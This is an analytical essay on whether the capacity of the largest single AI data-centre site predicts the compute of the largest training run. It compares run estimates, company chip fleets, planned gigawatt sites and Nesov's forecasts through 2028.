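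The rule worked well for the record runs of early and mid-2025. A forecaster who assumed that Grok 4 would use the same share of the largest site as Grok 3 would have predicted 6.3e26 FLOP, only a quarter too high. The same assumption would have overestimated GPT-5's training compute tenfold. The rule is therefore better at predicting how large a run could be than how large the next important model will be.

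Even the good matches are weaker evidence than they look. Epoch AI based its estimate for GPT-4.5 on the number of chips OpenAI probably used, so the estimate partly assumes a run close to the capacity of a large cluster. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, similarly calculates 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4, from 2023, based on rumours that OpenAI used 20,000 to 25,000 A100s. Comparing that result with the size of the cluster would be circular. Gemini Ultra, at an estimated 5e25 FLOP, was the other very large run of 2023, but Google trained it at several sites.

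Llama 3 405B is a clearer case because Meta published both the size of the cluster and the compute used for training. The cluster of 24,000 H100s could have performed 8.3e25 FLOP in 100 days, and the run used 46% of that.

A company's own largest site is more relevant to its runs than the world's largest. Microsoft's site in Goodyear, where OpenAI probably trained at least part of GPT-4.5, had 58,000 H100-equivalents in January 2025. It could have performed 2.0e26 FLOP in 100 days, half the estimated training compute of GPT-4.5. Unless the estimate is too high, OpenAI must have trained for longer or used other chips too. By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI could use a Microsoft site with 150,000 H100-equivalents, and the GPT-5 run needed only 12% of the FLOP that site could perform in 100 days. A shortage of chips at one site could plausibly have limited GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

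### Larger sites but no larger known run

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Between the model's release and late November 2026, the record for computing capacity at a single site grew from 300,000 to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 could now repeat the Grok 4 run in about ten days.

Frontier runs may have kept growing without outsiders knowing their size. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges having little data on closed models after early 2025. OpenAI, Google and Meta have not published the compute used for GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 or Muse Wonder. Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models but allows for exceptions.

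The gap also shows in the number of large runs. Epoch AI extrapolated that there would be around 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027. The list of the largest runs on record, which includes a model from 2026, has only three above that threshold: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4.

Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5, and possibly GPT-5.5, took about 1.3e27 FLOP in pretraining. The guess assumes 200,000 H100s or 300,000 Trainium2 chips running for three months in an 8-bit format. At the end of 2025, the largest site could have performed 3.2e27 FLOP in 100 days at that precision, so such a run would have used about 40% of that. If the guess is right, the largest runs of 2026 are much closer to the site rule than the published figures suggest.

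Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, says the compute of frontier runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, starting from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 4.9e27 FLOP by December 2026. Colossus 2 would need 96 days to complete a run of that size in 16-bit arithmetic. The trends in runs and in sites therefore still predict a largest run of almost the same size, but no one has disclosed a run close to it.

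### Why a large site may not train a large model

Several companies may share a site. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceXAI also uses Colossus 2, and Cursor trained its Composer model there with reinforcement learning. Reflection AI, a startup that builds open models, became another customer in June, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. The figure of 5.1e27 FLOP for Colossus 2 assumes that all of them give up their chips to a single run for 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that Cursor's Composer 2.5 took about 4e25 FLOP, which the whole site could do in less than a day.

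Serving users takes capacity away from training. If Anthropic had used 40% of New Carlisle for serving at the end of 2025, in line with its overall spending that year, 280,000 of the site's 470,000 H100-equivalents would have been left for everything else. That is less than the full capacity of Fairwater Atlanta, although OpenAI and Microsoft also have users to serve. A ranking by capacity available for training could differ a lot from Epoch AI's, but companies don't publish how they divide each site between training and serving.

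Companies also open their sites in stages, and announcements often give only the final size. Colossus 2 had 278,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, 556,000 in April 2026 and 1,112,000 in June. A run that started there in January could at first have used at most a quarter of the site's June capacity. SpaceX's filing to go public describes the first two stages as separate clusters, one with about 110,000 GB200 chips and the other with 110,000 newer GB300s. Epoch AI warns that a site may not be one training cluster even if all its servers share a network.

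The largest site sometimes underestimates the largest run, because a company can join several sites for one run. In November 2025, the largest single site was Fairwater Atlanta, with 370,000 H100-equivalents. But xAI's two Memphis sites together had about 550,000, and Google's three campuses around Columbus, Ohio, had about 440,000, even though Google has not held the single-site record since Colossus 1 overtook Papillion in 2024.

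Epoch AI says that training across campuses is uncommon and has been demonstrated only below frontier scale. That claim is hard to reconcile with Google's account of Gemini Ultra, which was larger than GPT-4 by the estimates above. It may be true of the runs with the most compute in 2025 and 2026, but too little is public to tell.

Finally, a company may not want to do the largest run it could, as OpenAI's choice for GPT-5 suggests. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and that some people suspect its training method was less advanced, which satellite images cannot show.

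### Two predictors that grow together

The main alternative to the site rule is that the largest run grows with the total supply of chips. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimated that the computing power used in frontier runs was growing about 2.4x a year, while the total stock of NVIDIA chips was growing 2.3x. It also divided the training compute of each of 19 runs by the run's duration to get its speed. That speed grew 3.2x a year, with a range of 2.3x to 4.3x, so the close match between 2.4 and 2.3 was partly luck.

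Newer figures are higher but still close together.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute of frontier runs | 5 times | since 2020 |
| Largest site, computing power | 3.3 times | August 2024 to November 2026 |
| Largest site, electric power | 2.3 times | mid-2024 to 2026 |
| World stock of AI chips, computing power | 3 times | 2025 |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | since 2024 |
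| OpenAI's fleet, computing power | 4 times | 2024 and 2025 |

The first row also includes longer training times, which have added a factor of about 1.4 a year and, as Epoch AI expects, will soon stop doing so. Without them, the computing power of the runs grew by

5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 3.6 times a year.

A forecaster in 2024 could have assumed that runs would grow with the largest site, by a factor of 3.3 a year, or with the world's stock of chips, by a factor of 3. After two years, the forecasts would be 10.9 and 9 times the starting value, a difference of about a fifth. The estimate for GPT-4.5's training run alone spans almost a factor of five, and so few runs are known that nobody could tell from growth rates which forecast was better. The largest site and the stock of chips both depend on the same chip factories and investment boom, so a close fit to either wouldn't show that it determines the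 size of runs.

Epoch AI points out that the chips used in frontier runs can outgrow the total stock of AI chips only by taking a larger share of it. That share can't exceed 100%, but the limit is still far away. By Epoch's figures, Colossus 1 had about 1.5% of the computing power of all AI chips sold by the end of 2024, and New Carlisle had 2.4% a year later.

Differences between companies are more informative than growth rates. The table lists each company's chip fleet at the end of 2025, as estimated in Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer, and the largest site the company was using around that time.

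| Company | Fleet (H100-equivalents) | Largest site | Site as a share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Fairwater Atlanta, 370,000 (shared) | 21% at most |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | New Albany, 210,000 | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | New Carlisle, 470,000 | 39% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Prometheus, 410,000 (January 2026) | 41% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Colossus 1 or 2, 280,000 each | 46% |

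The largest known training run of 2025 was SpaceXAI's Grok 4, and the company had the world's largest site for much of the time when it was probably training the model. If total fleet size determined run size, OpenAI and Google should have trained the largest models and SpaceXAI the smallest. SpaceXAI's earlier Grok 3 run was also about 80% as large as the GPT-4.5 run, although OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024 was almost four times the size of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1.

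This is the best evidence for the site rule in the record, but it comes from one company that may simply have been more willing to devote its compute to a single run. Google would be the ideal test because it has one of the largest fleets, relatively small sites and years of experience joining them. If its largest run since 2025 was too large for New Albany alone, the site rule fails for Google, but the company has not said how large its runs were.

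### Nesov's forecast for 2028

In 2025, Nesov forecast that no one was likely to have a 5-gigawatt training system by the end of 2028. The power of the largest systems had been growing about sixfold every two years, from 22 megawatts in 2022 to 150 in 2024 and an expected 900 in 2026. At that rate it would reach about 5 gigawatts in 2028, but the sites under construction pointed to only about 2.

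Nesov also argued that a company planning a much larger run would want one very large site to keep its options open, so the lack of such sites was evidence that no company was planning such a run, except perhaps for reinforcement learning.

For single sites, the forecast has held up well. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives these as the largest planned sites in November 2026:

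| Site | Planned power for computing equipment | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

Even including cooling, Fairwater Wisconsin would use only about 3 gigawatts. Companies have announced larger campuses, but none for 2028. TensorFeed lists Hyperion at up to 5 gigawatts by 2030, with a first phase of 1.5 gigawatts by late 2027. Epoch AI also records a planned 5-gigawatt campus in the United Arab Emirates, with 1 gigawatt for OpenAI's Stargate, and a South Korean project of up to 3 gigawatts planned for 2028. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so a 5-gigawatt site opening by the end of 2028 would need to be well under construction already, and Epoch AI's list includes no such site.

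Construction has also fallen behind some forecasts. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Fairwater Wisconsin to be complete by September 2027, and a year later it expected completion in the second quarter of 2028. In June 2026, it projected that a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would reach 990,000 H100-equivalents by mid-November, but the site was not among the five largest at the end of that month. (Other forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI had predicted a year in advance that Colossus 2 would lead in 2026 with 1.4 million H100-equivalents.)

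The forecast is less secure if a training system can span several sites. OpenAI could then reach 5 gigawatts, measured by the power of the computing equipment, by combining Fairwater Wisconsin, Stargate New Mexico, Abilene and Fairwater Atlanta. It would need all four at their planned or current capacities, and Microsoft would have to give up its share of two of them.

Nesov's own 2026 estimates of pretraining compute imply something like this, because they are based mainly on a share of a company's fleet, usually between a quarter and a third, rather than on its largest site.

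| Year of the model | Power used for pretraining | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3e27 FLOP |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6e27 FLOP |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2e28 FLOP |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8e28 FLOP |

The 3 gigawatts forecast for a 2028 model are more than any single site on Epoch AI's list will have. The 5 gigawatts for a 2029 model would come from the 17 gigawatts that the company has in late 2028, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier forecast unless the run starts in 2029. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* reports a slower forecast by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, which expected a leading run to need more than 4 gigawatts by 2030.

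The largest site and total capacity should give different predictions in 2027. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.8 million H100-equivalents early in the year and no site to be much larger until the second half. Google's Goodnight site would take the record in October with 2 million, only 1.4 times the record of November 2026. OpenAI forecasts that its total capacity will grow from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to more than 10 gigawatts in 2027.

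Epoch AI also predicted in November 2025 that the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents if runs kept growing at the same pace. On Epoch's current schedule, no single site will have that many before mid-November 2027, when Cedar Rapids is due to reach 3.5 million. Any earlier run of that size would have to span several sites. If the largest runs instead stay small enough to fit at Colossus 2 or Goodnight, the site rule will have passed its first hard test, provided the companies publish enough to check this.
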